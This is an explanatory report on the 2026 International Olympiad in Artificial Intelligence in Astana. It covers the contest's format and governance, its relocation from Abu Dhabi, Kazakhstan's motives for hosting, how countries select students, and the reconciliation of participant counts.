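# The Third International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, Astana, August 2026

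## What the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence is

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a yearly contest in which high-school students build machine-learning models under a time limit. Its third edition ran in Astana, Kazakhstan, from 2 to 8 August 2026. AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int’l AI Olympiad debut* reports 466 contestants from 108 countries and territories; other reports differ slightly. Russia's eight students won seven gold medals and one bronze. That put Russia first in the unofficial country table for the third year in a row, according to AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026), an announcement by the Russian industry association that helps train the team. One of the eight, Artem Gorokhov from St Petersburg, had the best individual result.

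A science olympiad is an international contest in a single subject for secondary-school students. Each country picks a small team through its own national olympiad. The students work on difficult problems over a few days, and the best win gold, silver and bronze medals. The mathematical olympiad is the oldest and largest, and took place for the 67th time in 2026. Olympiads usually aim to find talented teenagers and bring them together. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for example, lists discovering, encouraging and challenging them among its main objectives.

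The IOAI is most similar to the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), but it sets a different kind of problem. Informatics contestants write algorithms, exact procedures for tasks such as finding the shortest route through a road network. Under IOI 2026's *Contest Rules*, judges run each program on a series of test cases with limits on time and memory, and a correct and fast program passes them all. The IOAI deals with problems for which nobody can write down an exact procedure, such as telling whether a person or a chatbot wrote an essay. For these, programmers collect examples and have a computer fit a model to them. The resulting models are better or worse than one another rather than simply right or wrong.

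### Training a model: a small example

One task in Astana was to detect text generated by language models. A simplified version with invented numbers is enough to introduce the terms needed for the rest of the subject.

Suppose a contestant receives 10,000 short essays, half written by people and half by a language model, each labeled with its origin. A model here is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an essay and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a machine wrote the essay. Training means setting the parameters from examples. The contestant's program runs the model on a handful of essays, compares the outputs with the labels and computes an error, L. For each parameter w, it then calculates how L would change if w rose slightly, and replaces w with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. This moves each parameter slightly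 in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats the process thousands of times.

To judge the outcome, the contestant needs a metric, a rule that turns all the model's answers into one number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of essays that the model sorts correctly. Accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, the result of some simple solution. Here, labelling every essay as human scores 50%, so an accuracy of 80% is a real gain. If people had written nine in ten of the essays, the same rule would score 90%, and a model with 80% accuracy would be worse than the baseline. At the IOAI, a result equal to the baseline earns zero points on a task.

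A model with enough parameters can score 99% on the essays used for training and still do badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting. For example, if one human essay contains the word "zeppelin" and no machine essay does, training will push "zeppelin" towards "human", although the word has nothing to do with whether a human wrote the essay. Overfitting is the combined effect of thousands of such coincidences.

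The remedy is to hold some data back from training. The contestant trains on 8,000 essays (the training data) and uses another 1,000 (the validation data) to compare versions of the model. The best validation score becomes less reliable as the contestant compares more versions. On 1,000 essays, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will usually score anywhere from 77.5% to 82.5% by luck. Someone who tries fifty equally good versions and keeps the best scorer can expect a score of nearly 83%, if the versions make unrelated mistakes, but the model's true accuracy will still be 80%. The contestant therefore leaves the last 1,000 essays, the test data, untouched until the end. The IOAI hides both the validation and test sets from its contestants, using the first to give feedback during the round and the second to decide the final score.

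All this takes a lot of arithmetic. Training a fairly small language model, with 100 million parameters, takes about six operations per parameter for every word or word fragment. If each of the 8,000 essays has 300 fragments, one pass through them takes roughly 1.4 quadrillion operations. An ordinary processor doing 100 billion operations a second would take four hours. A graphics processor (GPU), a chip first designed for drawing images, does thousands of multiplications at once. At 30 trillion operations a second, it would finish in under a minute. A round at the IOAI lasts six hours, so a contestant without a GPU would have time to try about one idea.

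### Three editions and a fourth

The IOAI is one of several olympiads that Bulgaria started. EPALE, a European Commission website for adult education, lists earlier ones in informatics (1989), linguistics (2003) and European junior informatics (2017). The IOAI's regulations, which it published after its first year (IOAI, 2025), credit the idea to five people: Lora Dineva, Elena Marinova, Rositsa Dekova, Aleksandar Velinov and Iva Gumnishka. The legal founder is the LERAI Foundation, a non-profit organisation registered in Bulgaria in December 2023.

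The first edition followed eight months later in Burgas, on the Black Sea. It drew 41 teams from 32 countries and territories, with nearly 200 students, according to IOAI's *The World’s Best Students in AI Honoured* (2024). Unlike in the present contest, teams competed for the medals. They sat a scientific round on machine learning, language processing and computer vision, and then a practical round on AI and the arts, in which they used image and video generators to illustrate a song. Poland Weekly (2024) reported that 21 teams, about half the field, won medals in each round. The list of founding participants in the regulations does not include Russia, but it does include "team Letovo", and Letovo is a school in Moscow. The first of Russia's three victories therefore presumably belongs to a team that did not compete under the country's name.

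By the second edition, in Beijing in August 2025, the organisers had settled on roughly today's format. The rules covered an individual contest, a team contest and a simpler contest for newcomers (IOAI, 2025), and medals now went to individual students. The olympiad had grown to 310 students from 63 countries and territories (Pokidaev, 2026, *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date*).

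The Astana olympiad, which replaced Abu Dhabi's at short notice, was about 50% larger. *AI Model Track*, an IOAI page for companies and laboratories that might enter AI systems, calls the IOAI the second-largest international science olympiad in the world. It is at least larger than the International Olympiad in Informatics, which is 35 years older and met in Tashkent the same month with 375 students from 92 countries, according to Astana TV's *Қазақстандық оқушы әлемдегі үздік бес жас бағдарламашының қатарына енді* (2026). Comparing student numbers somewhat favours the IOAI, because it lets countries enter a second team of four. The number of countries is a better comparison, and the IOAI is ahead on that too.

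The fourth edition will run in Singapore from 4 to 10 July 2027. The university NTU Singapore and the national programme AI Singapore will host it jointly. According to NTU, the IOAI announced the choice of Singapore at the closing ceremony in Astana.

### The four contests in Astana

IOAI's *Contest Rules* for 2026 cover three contests for students, and a fourth, for AI systems, ran beside them:

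- In the individual contest, students worked alone through two six-hour rounds of three tasks each, on 4 and 6 August; only this contest decides medals.
- The GAITE contest (Global AI Talent Empowerment) is a simpler version of the individual contest, with hints and its own awards, for countries with little olympiad experience.
- In the Team Challenge, national teams programmed robots, first in simulation and then, for the best ten teams, on physical machines.
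- In the AI Models Track, also known as IOAI², AI systems attempted the students' problems without human help and had a ranking of their own.

### Who runs it and who pays

The General Assembly is formally the highest authority. Each accredited country has one vote there, each member of the International Board has two, and each member of the LERAI Foundation has three. With a hundred delegations present, the extra votes matter little. The founders have more influence through LERAI, which fills up to three of at most eleven Board seats, without term limits, and owns the olympiad's name and logo. An amendment to the regulations reaches the Assembly only if a majority of the Board has backed it. LERAI may also take over the whole operation if the Board asks it to, or if the Board stops functioning for three months.

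Between assemblies, the Board chooses the hosts, accredits one organisation per country to select the students, and approves the contest rules and medal criteria. Elena Marinova, one of the five initiators, chairs it.

The problems come from the International Scientific Committee, led by Ali Sharifi of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The committee maintains the syllabus, invites proposals for tasks, and tests and finalises the ones it chooses. During the olympiad, some of its members join invited experts to form a jury, usually of five people. The jury answers contestants' questions about the wording of tasks, scores the solutions, hears appeals and draws up the ranking used to award the medals.

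Many of the people who run IOAI also have a stake in how a particular country does. IOAI's *International Board* lists organisers of the national olympiads of Brazil, China, Singapore and the United States. The Board's secretary, Katya Protsko, heads olympiad programmes at Central University, which helps prepare the Russian team. This is hard to avoid in a young olympiad, because most people who know how to run such a contest already run one at home. To keep these people away from the problems, the 2025 regulations bar Board members from the scientific committee, except for the committee's own representative, and bar anyone who worked on that year's tasks from being a team leader. However, the current Board list includes both the committee's chair and its secretary, so the separation looks looser in practice than in the regulations.

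Delegations pay for their own flights, visas and insurance, plus a registration fee that covers beds, meals and local transport. LERAI collects the fees, passes up to 80% of them to the host and normally keeps the rest as a reserve. The host must fund whatever the fees do not cover, including computing power, venues, medals and the travel of jury members whose employers do not pay for it. The 2026 host was the Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan, according to IOAI's *Republic of Kazakhstan*. Sponsors also contribute, and that year's global partners included Google, Huawei and several trading firms, such as Jane Street and IMC.

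The cost of flights and fees could easily keep poorer countries from sending a team. When registration closed, the IOAI announced financial help for 40 countries and territories, more than twice as many as in 2025. That is over a third of those that took part, and the help probably accounts for some of the growth in participation.

### A different olympiad with almost the same name

The International AI Olympiad (IAIO) is a separate and much smaller event. The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana, Slovenia, organises it with ACM Slovenia, a computing society. Its second edition ended on 27 February 2026, five months before Astana. IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026) reports 98 students from 24 countries, while UOI's *IAIO 2026*, a report on the Ukrainian team, gives the number of students as 95. Vietnam will host the next edition in 2027.

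The two contests also test different skills. IOAI medals depend entirely on building working models. The IAIO has a theoretical round in mathematics, logic, physics and data science, and a practical round in which students program solutions to sustainability problems on Zindi, an online platform for data-science competitions.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adds to the confusion because it is connected with both olympiads. It gave its patronage to the IOAI in 2026, and IRCAI operates under its auspices. A third event has also used the title. In 2024 the Saudi data and AI authority, SDAIA, held what it called the first International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence and gave medals to 44 students, according to AAP's *SDAIA Awards Medals to 44 Students from Over 25 Countries*. A student's medal from "the international AI olympiad" may therefore come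 from any of the three. The surest way to tell is by the host city, since the IOAI's host cities are Burgas, Beijing and Astana.

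## How the olympiad came to Astana and what Kazakhstan wanted from it

The IOAI first gave its 2026 edition to Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a graduate university devoted to AI, was to host it. The dates were already 2 to 8 August. On an IOAI page for prospective delegations, *2026 United Arab Emirates*, the organisers recommended Abu Dhabi as the world's safest city eight years running.

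### From Abu Dhabi to Astana

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran retaliated with strikes on the UAE and several of its neighbours. *This is Dubai's ultimate nightmare* (Melley, 2026) reported one person dead and seven injured at Abu Dhabi's airport. The UAE closed its airspace. Its defence ministry said air defences dealt with 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones in the first two days. Schools and universities switched to remote teaching, according to MEED's *UAE air defences hold firm in face of Iranian attacks*.

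The attacks were still going on in mid-March. On 17 March the aviation authority again temporarily closed the country's entire airspace, according to Nepal News' *UAE shuts airspace following Iranian missile, drone strikes* (2026). The same day, falling debris killed a 47-year-old man in the Baniyas area of Abu Dhabi, according to Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war.

Four days later, Elena Marinova, who chairs the IOAI's Board, announced the move to Astana in a letter on the olympiad's website (IOAI, 2026). She cited only "recent developments in the Middle East" and wrote that the IOAI and MBZUAI had decided together to leave as a precaution. She gave five reasons for choosing Astana: the city was safe, it was fairly easy to reach, the local organisers were experienced and ready to start, the government backed the event, and the dates could stay the same.

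Many cities are safe and easy to reach, so the last three reasons probably narrowed the choice more. The Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan (CPFED) had already staged international science olympiads and the world finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university students. It had also begun preparing before Marinova's letter appeared.

The host country also had to be open to students from countries in conflict with one another. The 106 countries and territories registered by 30 June included Iran, Israel and the United States, as well as Russia and Ukraine, according to IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026), a set of slides for delegations. The UAE had not registered by then.

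Waiting for the war to end would have been risky. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire in April, but in May Iran fired on the UAE again, and the UAE restricted flights until at least 11 May, according to Nukta's *UAE restricts airspace after Iranian missile and drone attack*. Abu Dhabi might still have been calm enough by August, but delegations from a hundred countries had to book flights and apply for visas well before then.

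Like the IOAI, the 2026 world wrestling championships moved from the Gulf to Kazakhstan. The Astana Times' *Astana Selected to Host 2026 Wrestling World Championship* reported that Astana took over as host from Manama in Bahrain. MBZUAI stayed with the olympiad as one of its global partners.

### Four months to prepare

The new host had 134 days between the announcement and the arrival of the teams. It needed beds and three meals a day for nearly 500 students and their team leaders, and a hall where all the contestants could work together for six hours. It also needed separate rooms for the team leaders, who translated the problems between 5 and 8 a.m. before each round and then stayed in quarantine until after the round had started.

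The Kazakh National University of Sports met most of these needs on one campus. Both individual rounds and the closing ceremony took place in its main hall. The opening ceremony was at the city's Congress Center, and the robot final was at Alem.ai, a state-backed AI centre.

CPFED organised the olympiad. According to Astana Hub (2026), the city administration and two ministries supported the event, one responsible for AI and digital development and the other for education. Astana Hub, a technology park for start-ups, was a local partner, as were the software companies Documentolog and Higgsfield AI.

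The largest local sponsor was Kaspi.kz, a payments and online-shopping company, which was named general partner. The next largest was Freedom Holding Corp., a financial group, which was the "diamond" sponsor. Marinova later said that local companies had offered help as soon as the IOAI chose Kazakhstan, and called the four-month preparation impressive. Her remarks appear in Время's *Все восемь участников сборной Казахстана завоевали медали на IOAI 2026* (2026), an article that reads in places like an advertisement for Kaspi. The short timetable is documented, but the praise comes from people with an interest in the event's success.

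Most of the recorded problems before the event were logistical. On 30 June, less than five weeks before the teams arrived, the hotel for delegations still had no confirmed prices. The organisers could promise only that special room requests would cost less than 100 euros per person a night and that details would follow in two weeks. They had arranged all the jury's tickets, and 125 people had filled in the visa form, which the organisers asked the rest not to ignore. Astana was also due to host the Games of the Future, another international event, from 29 July to 9 August, which may have made rooms harder to find.

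The organisers do not seem to have published a total cost, or the amounts that the government and the sponsors contributed. The clearest published figures are for bonuses to Kazakhstan's own team, which Kaspi and Freedom agreed to fund:

| Recipient | Bonus in tenge | Approximate value in US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Gold medallist | 6.5 million | 13,700 |
| Silver medallist | 4.3 million | 9,100 |
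| Bronze medallist | 2.2 million | 4,600 |
| Each coach | 2 million | 4,200 |

All eight members of the home team won medals, so the students' bonuses come to 30.4 million tenge, or about $64,000. These bonuses were separate from the cost of running the olympiad.

The sponsors had their own reasons to pay. Kaspi, which launched an AI assistant called Kasper in 2026, needs programmers and AI researchers. It also helps CPFED prepare the national team, so it backed both the olympiad and one of the competing teams. Anuar Aimoldin, a member of the IOAI's scientific committee, told Время that sponsorship makes a company known to the strongest young people in the world. The foreign trading firms among the global partners were probably interested in recruitment too.

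### What UNESCO's patronage means

On 20 April, a month after the move, the organisers announced that UNESCO had granted its patronage to the 2026 edition. Through patronage, UNESCO endorses a particular activity and lets the organisers use its name and logo, but takes on no financial or legal responsibility. IOAI (2026) described the patronage as recognition that the olympiad's aims match UNESCO's own in science education, dialogue between cultures and the ethical development of AI. The announcement did not mention any funding, or any role for UNESCO in setting problems, judging solutions or awarding medals.

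UNESCO contributed to the programme around the contest. The schedule included a UNESCO lecture on AI for the contestants on 5 August and a meeting with the International Board later that afternoon. In April, IOAI (2026) told its members that it and UNESCO were still writing a teaching module on AI ethics for the first round of national selection in 2026/2027. The module could reach far more students than the lecture, because many more sit a first national round than travel to the final.

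On 6 August, UNESCO was also due to moderate a session for team leaders on Kazakhstan's AI strategy. Neither this session nor UNESCO's patronage of the olympiad means that UNESCO has assessed the strategy. The president of Kazakhstan also gave the olympiad his patronage, according to JasAlash.kz's *Мемлекет басшысы Астанада жасанды интеллект бойынша IOAI-2026 халықаралық олимпиадасын ашты* (2026).

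### The president's speech

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev opened the olympiad on 3 August. The deputy prime minister responsible for AI, the head of the presidential administration and two other ministers attended. Besides Tokayev, the speakers were Marinova, CPFED's president Bagdat Mussin, the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee, and the heads of Kaspi and Freedom. The organisers showed Tokayev the contest tasks and a robot working on its own.

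In the speech, Tokayev said that the students' knowledge could lead to new solutions in medicine, education and environmental protection. He added that an olympiad is valuable for more than its medals, and that learning from one another and making friends matter most.

The rest was about Kazakhstan, which Tokayev said had made a "strategic choice" in favour of digital development. He linked the event to three things:

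- **A fully digital state.** In his 2025 address to the nation, Tokayev had set the goal of making Kazakhstan one within three years, so by about 2028.
- **A themed year.** Kazakhstan had declared 2026 the Year of Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence, which Tokayev presented as a means to that goal.
- **An international ranking.** Kazakhstan is 24th of 193 countries in the United Nations E-Government Development Index.

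He also said that the new constitution, in force since 1 July, commits the country to development through innovation. He added that all this was only the beginning.

The ranking is an achievement, but it has little to do with AI. The index combines scores for online public services, telecommunications and education. A country can do well in it by letting people register a business or obtain a certificate online, without training any machine-learning engineers. Pokidaev similarly distinguishes between Kazakhstan's established strength in digital public services, which the ranking reflects, and its newer AI strategy, which is about training people and building computing capacity.

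The digital-state goal is harder to assess, because it is unclear what would count as reaching it. A more concrete target is to train one million people in AI skills over five years, including students, civil servants and business employees. But it is not clear how much a person has to learn to be counted, so either a short course on using a chatbot or a year of machine learning could count. *Hosting Global AI Olympiad, Kazakhstan Looks Beyond Competition* (Birbayeva, 2026) reported that Kazakhstan has also brought AI into university curricula and put its first AI supercomputers into service.

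Kazakhstan adopted the digital-state goal and the training target before March 2026, when the olympiad was still due to take place in Abu Dhabi. The government therefore did not plan its AI policy around the event. When the war moved the olympiad to Astana, the government gained a chance to promote that policy to delegations from a hundred countries.

### Alem.ai, the showcase

Alem.ai, an international centre for AI training and research, opened in Astana in October 2025. It offers training in 11 fields, from programming and robotics to animation, filmmaking and digital music, according to gov.kz's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev visited the International Artificial Intelligence Center Alem.ai*. The government also planned to open an AI research university there on 1 September 2026. Its students would have access to alem.cloud, a national computing service, and AlemLLM, a national language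 model.

Most of the visitors went to the Alem.ai centre during the week. Contestants toured it on 5 August. Team leaders visited on 6 August, during the second individual round, and heard about the national AI strategy. The ten best teams returned on 7 August for the robot final. But the contest that decides the medals took place at the sports university, so Alem.ai served mainly as a showcase and as the venue for the robot final.

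Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, later visited the centre on 23 October and heard about a plan to make Kazakhstan a global hub for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. gov.kz's *NVIDIA Founder and CEO Visits Astana for the First Time* (2026) describes the visit without connecting it to the olympiad, and there is no evidence that one led to the other.

### Aims and measured effects

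During the olympiad, the city administration declared in Astana.kz's *Astana Hosts IOAI 2026* (2026) that hosting it "strengthens Astana’s position" as an international centre for science, technology and education. DKNews.kz's *500 Young AI Talents from 103 Countries Gather in Astana* (2026) was more cautious, saying that contacts made during the week could later develop into research teams, educational programmes and start-ups. Both statements express hopes, and nobody appears to have measured the olympiad's effect on Kazakhstan's schools, training or jobs.

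Kazakhstan's medals in 2026 are not evidence of such an effect. The country had already won seven medals in Beijing in 2025, before anyone planned to hold the event in Astana, and its 2026 team had come through years of schooling and a national selection. If hosting has an effect, it should show up later, for example in the number of students who enter Kazakhstan's national AI olympiad in 2027.

A rise in entries would still be hard to interpret, because more teenagers might enter after seeing the olympiad on television or because their schools had started to teach AI. Tengrinews reported in *Tokayev instructed to accelerate the introduction of AI into the educational process* that Tokayev had separately told teachers to speed up the introduction of AI in education. Comparing Kazakhstan with neighbouring countries that had similar school reforms but did not host would help separate the two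 causes.

Any effect on jobs will take longer still to appear, because the contestants are still at school and most will not look for work for several years. The experts that Birbayeva cites expect Kazakhstan's long-term success to depend less on attracting talent than on keeping it and on turning research into products. Hosting could even make talent harder to keep, since an olympiad also introduces the country's best students to foreign universities and employers. To find out whether it does, someone would have to follow the Kazakh contestants for several years and record where they study and work.

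## How countries enter and choose their students

The IOAI accredits one organisation per country to choose the team, and students cannot sign up directly. The organisations listed in the IOAI's *Countries & territories* include Vietnam's education ministry, the computer science department at Cambridge and, for Cyprus, the software company JetBrains. The Isle of Man's linguistics olympiad chooses the island's team. By 30 June 2026, 131 countries and territories had an accredited organisation, according to the IOAI.

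### Who may compete

In 2025 the IOAI required contestants to be high-school students who lived in the country they represented and were under 20 on the first day of the individual contest. ACM India, which selects the Indian team, applied almost the same age limit for 2026. It admitted students born after 2 August 2006, so that they would be under 20 when the event began, according to *'Indian National AI Olympiad 2026' registrations open to nurture school-level AI talent* (2025).

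The residence rule is based on where students live, regardless of citizenship, so a foreign student who lives and goes to school in Cyprus could compete for Cyprus.

The organisers seem to apply the school rule loosely, allowing students to compete in the summer after they leave school. Six of the eight Russians in Astana were listed in the 11th grade, the last year of Russian school, and the contest took place in August. Yevgeny Shkumat, who won a bronze medal for Belarus, had already graduated and enrolled at university when BelTA interviewed him for *Medals in AI. How Belarus prepares winners of international Olympiads* (2026).

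A team has up to four students and one leader, and a country may send two teams. Armenia sent two full teams, according to ARKA's *Armenian schoolchildren win two bronze medals at International Olympiad on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as did Russia and Kazakhstan. When registration closed, the IOAI counted 103 countries and territories and "more than 120 teams", so only about twenty countries can have entered a second team. Students win medals individually, so a second team doubles a country's chances of winning them.

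### National olympiads

Some countries have no AI contest of their own. Romania picks from the prize-winners of its olympiads in mathematics, informatics and linguistics and of two other contests, Acadnet and InfoEducație. Bulgaria uses its selection for the international olympiads in the same three subjects, and Egypt uses its selection for the informatics olympiad. This is cheap and finds students who are good at mathematics and programming, though some of them may never have trained a model. They can learn a lot in a few months. Astana Hub reported that Romania won a gold medal in Beijing in 2025.

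Other countries run a separate AI olympiad, sometimes on a huge scale. The table shows how five of them narrow the field.

| Country or territory | Season | How the field narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2025 | More than 716,000 entrants, then 28 students, then a team of 4 |
| Russia | 2025/26 | 52,260 registrations for the qualifying round, then 60 students, then 8 |
| Hong Kong | 2026 | More than 800 entrants, then 25, then 12, then 8 |
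| China | 2025 | More than 160 students in the national final, then 8 |
| Japan | 2026 | The top 10% of a ten-day contest, then 8, then 4 |

Brazil's first round had about 965,000 entrants in 2026, a third more than the year before. That is more than 18 times the number of registrations for Russia's qualifying round, yet Russia led the country table. The number of entrants shows how many teenagers the organisers reached, but it is a much weaker guide to the strength of the final team, because most entrants probably sat one online test and went no further.

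**Russia** has a training round, a qualifying round, a main round and a final. The organisers reported 72,316 registrations for the training round in autumn 2025 and 52,260 for the qualifying round. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and machine learning. After plagiarism checks, the organisers disqualified 977 students, just under 2% of those registered for the qualifying round. The share among students who took part must have been higher, since some who register never compete. Plagiarism checks are best at catching students who copied from one another, and could easily miss a student who had a chatbot write fresh code.

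The last stage was harder to cheat in because the students attended in person. Sixty students from 23 cities came to SberUniversity, Sberbank's corporate university, for the Northern Eurasia olympiad (NEOAI), where the organisers chose the national team. The students had qualified through a three-day round, according to AI Alliance.

**Japan** starts with a ten-day data-science competition in which students build models from data. The work is similar to the IOAI's tasks, but students do it at home and could easily get outside help. Those in the top 10% therefore face further rounds, in which they submit written reports on their solutions and sit 30-minute technical interviews that would be hard for a student who did not write the code. The organisers then take eight students to the Asia-Pacific olympiad and choose four of them for the IOAI. No other country requires its students to pass both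 a national and a regional selection.

**China** selects its students through a two-round contest called NOAI, which the organisation ITCCC runs. In 2025 all finalists took the final at the same time.

**Poland** opens its online first round to every high-school student in the country. The best students advance to a second round in Kraków, Poznań, Wrocław or Warsaw, and the best of those go on to a national final.

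**Vietnam and Kazakhstan** each won three gold medals at the IOAI in Beijing, but they have published little about how they choose their students. The IOAI's list describes Vietnam's team only as the best students in the national selection, and Kazakhstan's selection only as "rigorous". Kazakhstan's students practised in 2026 at a contest called EUROAI, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakh Students Win Gold at European AI Olympiad* (2026). EUROAI is separate from the IOAI's own European olympiad, which starts in 2027.

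Smaller or newer programmes often borrow from existing ones. Norway's AI olympiad shares its first two rounds with the informatics olympiad, and 1,180 people took part in the first round in 2025/26. In the Philippines, a university start-up incubator, Ateneo BUILD, runs an open national selection and mentors the four winners, according to Asia Research News' *Open call for Pinoy HS students to compete in world AI olympiad*.

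These contests test different abilities. Singapore's preliminary round has 300 multiple-choice questions in three hours, or 36 seconds per question, which rewards quick recall of the subject. The IOAI gives students two hours per task and rewards patience with a model that does not work at first. Singapore compensates in its final, where the top 150 students also write Python programs. Multiple-choice questions are probably a reasonable first filter, since a computer can mark thousands of answers at once, but they would be a poor way to pick the last eight students.

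### Regional olympiads

There are now regional olympiads between the national contests and the IOAI. The African olympiad (AOAI) took place in Sousse, Tunisia, from 9 to 12 April 2026, with some contestants online. IOAI had announced Tunisia as host in December 2025. The first Asia-Pacific olympiad (APOAI), organised by China, ran from 13 to 20 June. Contestants had six hours to solve four problems. Eighteen countries and territories took part, and the eight students from the Philippines tied for sixth place (Baclig, 2026, *Filipino students win 4 medals in Asia-Pacific AI Olympiad*).

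The IOAI plans a first European olympiad in Serbia in 2027 and is developing one for the Americas. There are also contests for smaller areas, including North America, North Africa and northern Eurasia. The North American contest is also the United States' national selection. Nearly 200 students reached its second round at Harvard and MIT in April 2026, and the organisers chose the team at a camp in June.

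A country that cannot yet run a good contest of its own can use a regional olympiad to select its team. Kyrgyzstan chose its 2025 team from the results of that year's NEOAI final, according to The Caspian Post's *Kyrgyz Schoolboy Wins Bronze at International AI Olympiad in China* (2025). In 2026, 164 candidates from 17 countries took part in NEOAI's remote stages.

Countries that received financial help could not have used the Asia-Pacific olympiad to choose their 2026 teams, because they had to submit their contestants' names and passport details by 20 May, more than three weeks before it began. This should be less of a problem in 2027, when the Asia-Pacific olympiad moves to April. Russia will host it, so Central University and the AI Alliance, which prepare the Russian team, will run a contest that some rival countries may use to choose theirs.

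### Training the chosen students

Russia's eight students had two months of intensive training between selection and the olympiad, led by Central University, with an individual programme for each student. The trainers included researchers from Huawei and from Sberbank's devices business, and two Kaggle Competitions Grandmasters, who hold the top rank on a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Several of the trainers had prepared the winning teams of 2024 and 2025.

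It is hard to tell how much the training adds. The AI Alliance credits its training system for the team's consistency, but the Alliance helps run that system. The students had also been selected from tens of thousands over several rounds, so they would probably have done well with less coaching. A fair test would compare students of similar ability with and without the training, which can't be done with eight selected students.

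Experience is another advantage. A country in its third year has former contestants who can describe the contest hall, the platform and the usual mistakes. Shkumat told BelTA that nerves were probably the hardest part, because both the student and Belarus were at the olympiad for the first time.

The IOAI offers some preparation to everyone. From 1 to 15 July 2026, teams could work on the home tasks, three practice problems that do not count towards the result. The IOAI used this round to introduce them to the contest platform before they travelled. It also has an online Education Hub with problems from earlier contests, to which 18 countries, territories and regional olympiads had contributed by May. Old problems alone would not have been enough preparation, because the syllabus had grown to include audio models and diffusion models (which generate images by gradually removing noise).

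### How many students and countries came

Published counts for the Astana olympiad range from 95 to 110 countries and from 440 to "more than 500" students. Most of the differences arise because the sources counted different things or counted at different times.

| Countries | Students or participants | Source | What the figure most likely counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 440, in 118 teams | JetBrains | Registrations in late May |
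| 103 | More than 120 teams | IOAI | Registrations at the close |
| 106 | – | IOAI | Registrations on 30 June |
| 105 | 465 | AI Alliance | Russia's opponents, without Russia |
| 108 | 466 | AlphaGalileo | Contestants who took part |
| 108 | 473 | TÜBİTAK | Students, on a slightly wider definition |
| 110 | About 500 | Astana Hub | Probably a rounded count of everyone attending |

The lowest figures appear without explanation in JetBrains' *Cyprus IOAI Team Training*. The IOAI had exactly 95 registered countries on 20 May, so JetBrains may well have used a registration list from about that time. Late registration ran until 31 May, and the total rose to 103, then to 106 by 30 June.

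The number of countries rose from 106 on the June list to 108 on the final list of participants. Three countries, including the original host, joined late (Denmark, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates), and Mauritius dropped out.

The Russian figure may be consistent with the others. According to the AI Alliance, the Russian team competed *against* 465 students from 105 countries, which, read literally, excludes Russia and its eight students. Adding them gives 106 countries, the same as the June registration count, and 473 students. *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from TÜBİTAK, the Turkish research council that organises Türkiye's team, also reports 473 students.

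The two figures, 473 and 466, differ by seven. A likely reason is that a few students registered but did not compete, since under the 2025 rules the organisers count only contestants who take part on at least one day. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. Geotimes' *საქართველოს ეროვნული AI ნაკრების ტრიუმფი IOAI 2026-ზე* (2026), a Georgian report, gives a figure of 109 countries, which is also unexplained. Argentina may be the extra one, because the AI Alliance names it among the competitors although it is on neither the June list nor the final one.

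Before the event, DKNews.kz reported that the organisers expected nearly 500 "young AI specialists, mentors and delegation leaders". A few days later, Pokidaev wrote of more than 500 high-school students, a figure that probably included the adults. Astana Hub used the vaguer term "participants".

The figures of 466 contestants and 108 countries and territories are therefore reliable, and the number of contestants grew about 50% from Beijing's 310. TÜBİTAK's total would make the growth 53%. The AI Alliance gives 64%, which would require about 508 students in Astana or about 285 in Beijing. That figure may come from dividing the "more than 500" by the Beijing total.

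The number of countries grew 71%, from 63 to 108. The number of students grew more slowly, so the average delegation shrank from 4.9 students to 4.3. This would be expected if most of the growth came from new countries sending a single team, sometimes an incomplete one.

### The GAITE contest

The idea for GAITE, the simpler contest for newcomers, came after the first edition. According to IOAI's *National Olympiad in AI (NOAI)*, the founders were trying to recruit more members and noticed that many countries had hardly appeared at any science olympiad.

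Any country may choose GAITE, including one with a long olympiad record, although a strong country would have little reason to. The IOAI sets these conditions:

- A country enters one team, and cannot take part in GAITE and the main contest in the same year.
- It may stay for at most five years, and once it moves to the main contest it cannot return.
- It may choose its students as it likes at first, but should have a national selection by the end of the period.

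A country can also register through a regional hub. Rwanda runs the hub for Africa, Brazil runs the one for South and Central America, China and Japan jointly run one for Asia-Pacific, and Serbia runs one for its Adriatic neighbours. GAITE has its own syllabus, and its organisers help countries set up their selection.

Under the 2025 rules, GAITE contestants had first-day tasks like those of the individual contest, but could ask for hints. The second-day tasks were easier, and hints were again available. The organisers promised to explain before the contest how hints would affect the score. Presumably each hint lowered it, since otherwise everyone would take all of them. In 2026 the IOAI's slides for delegations described the format as the IOAI competition "+ hints".

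The students have their own scoreboard and receive awards instead of medals, in the same proportions as gold, silver and bronze. About the top twelfth receive a Level One award, the rest of the top quarter Level Two, and the rest of the top half Level Three. With 28 students, three would receive Level One, four Level Two and seven Level Three, barring ties.

The IOAI held the GAITE contest in Astana in the same hall and at the same hours as the individual contest. It does not appear to have published the number of GAITE entrants or the winners. The closest available figure is from 30 June, when seven of the 131 accepted countries and territories belonged to GAITE. Rwanda is probably one of the seven. It took part in Astana, and the IOAI lists Rwanda's two ministries as "approved", the word it uses for GAITE members, rather than "accredited".

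Seven countries could send at most 28 contestants, four each. The IOAI gained 45 countries and 156 students between Beijing and Astana, so GAITE would explain less than a fifth of either increase even if all seven countries were new and sent full teams. Its share is probably smaller, because GAITE already existed in 2025 and some of the seven may have competed then. The estimate would be too low only if many countries switched to GAITE in July, when the organisers still allowed it.

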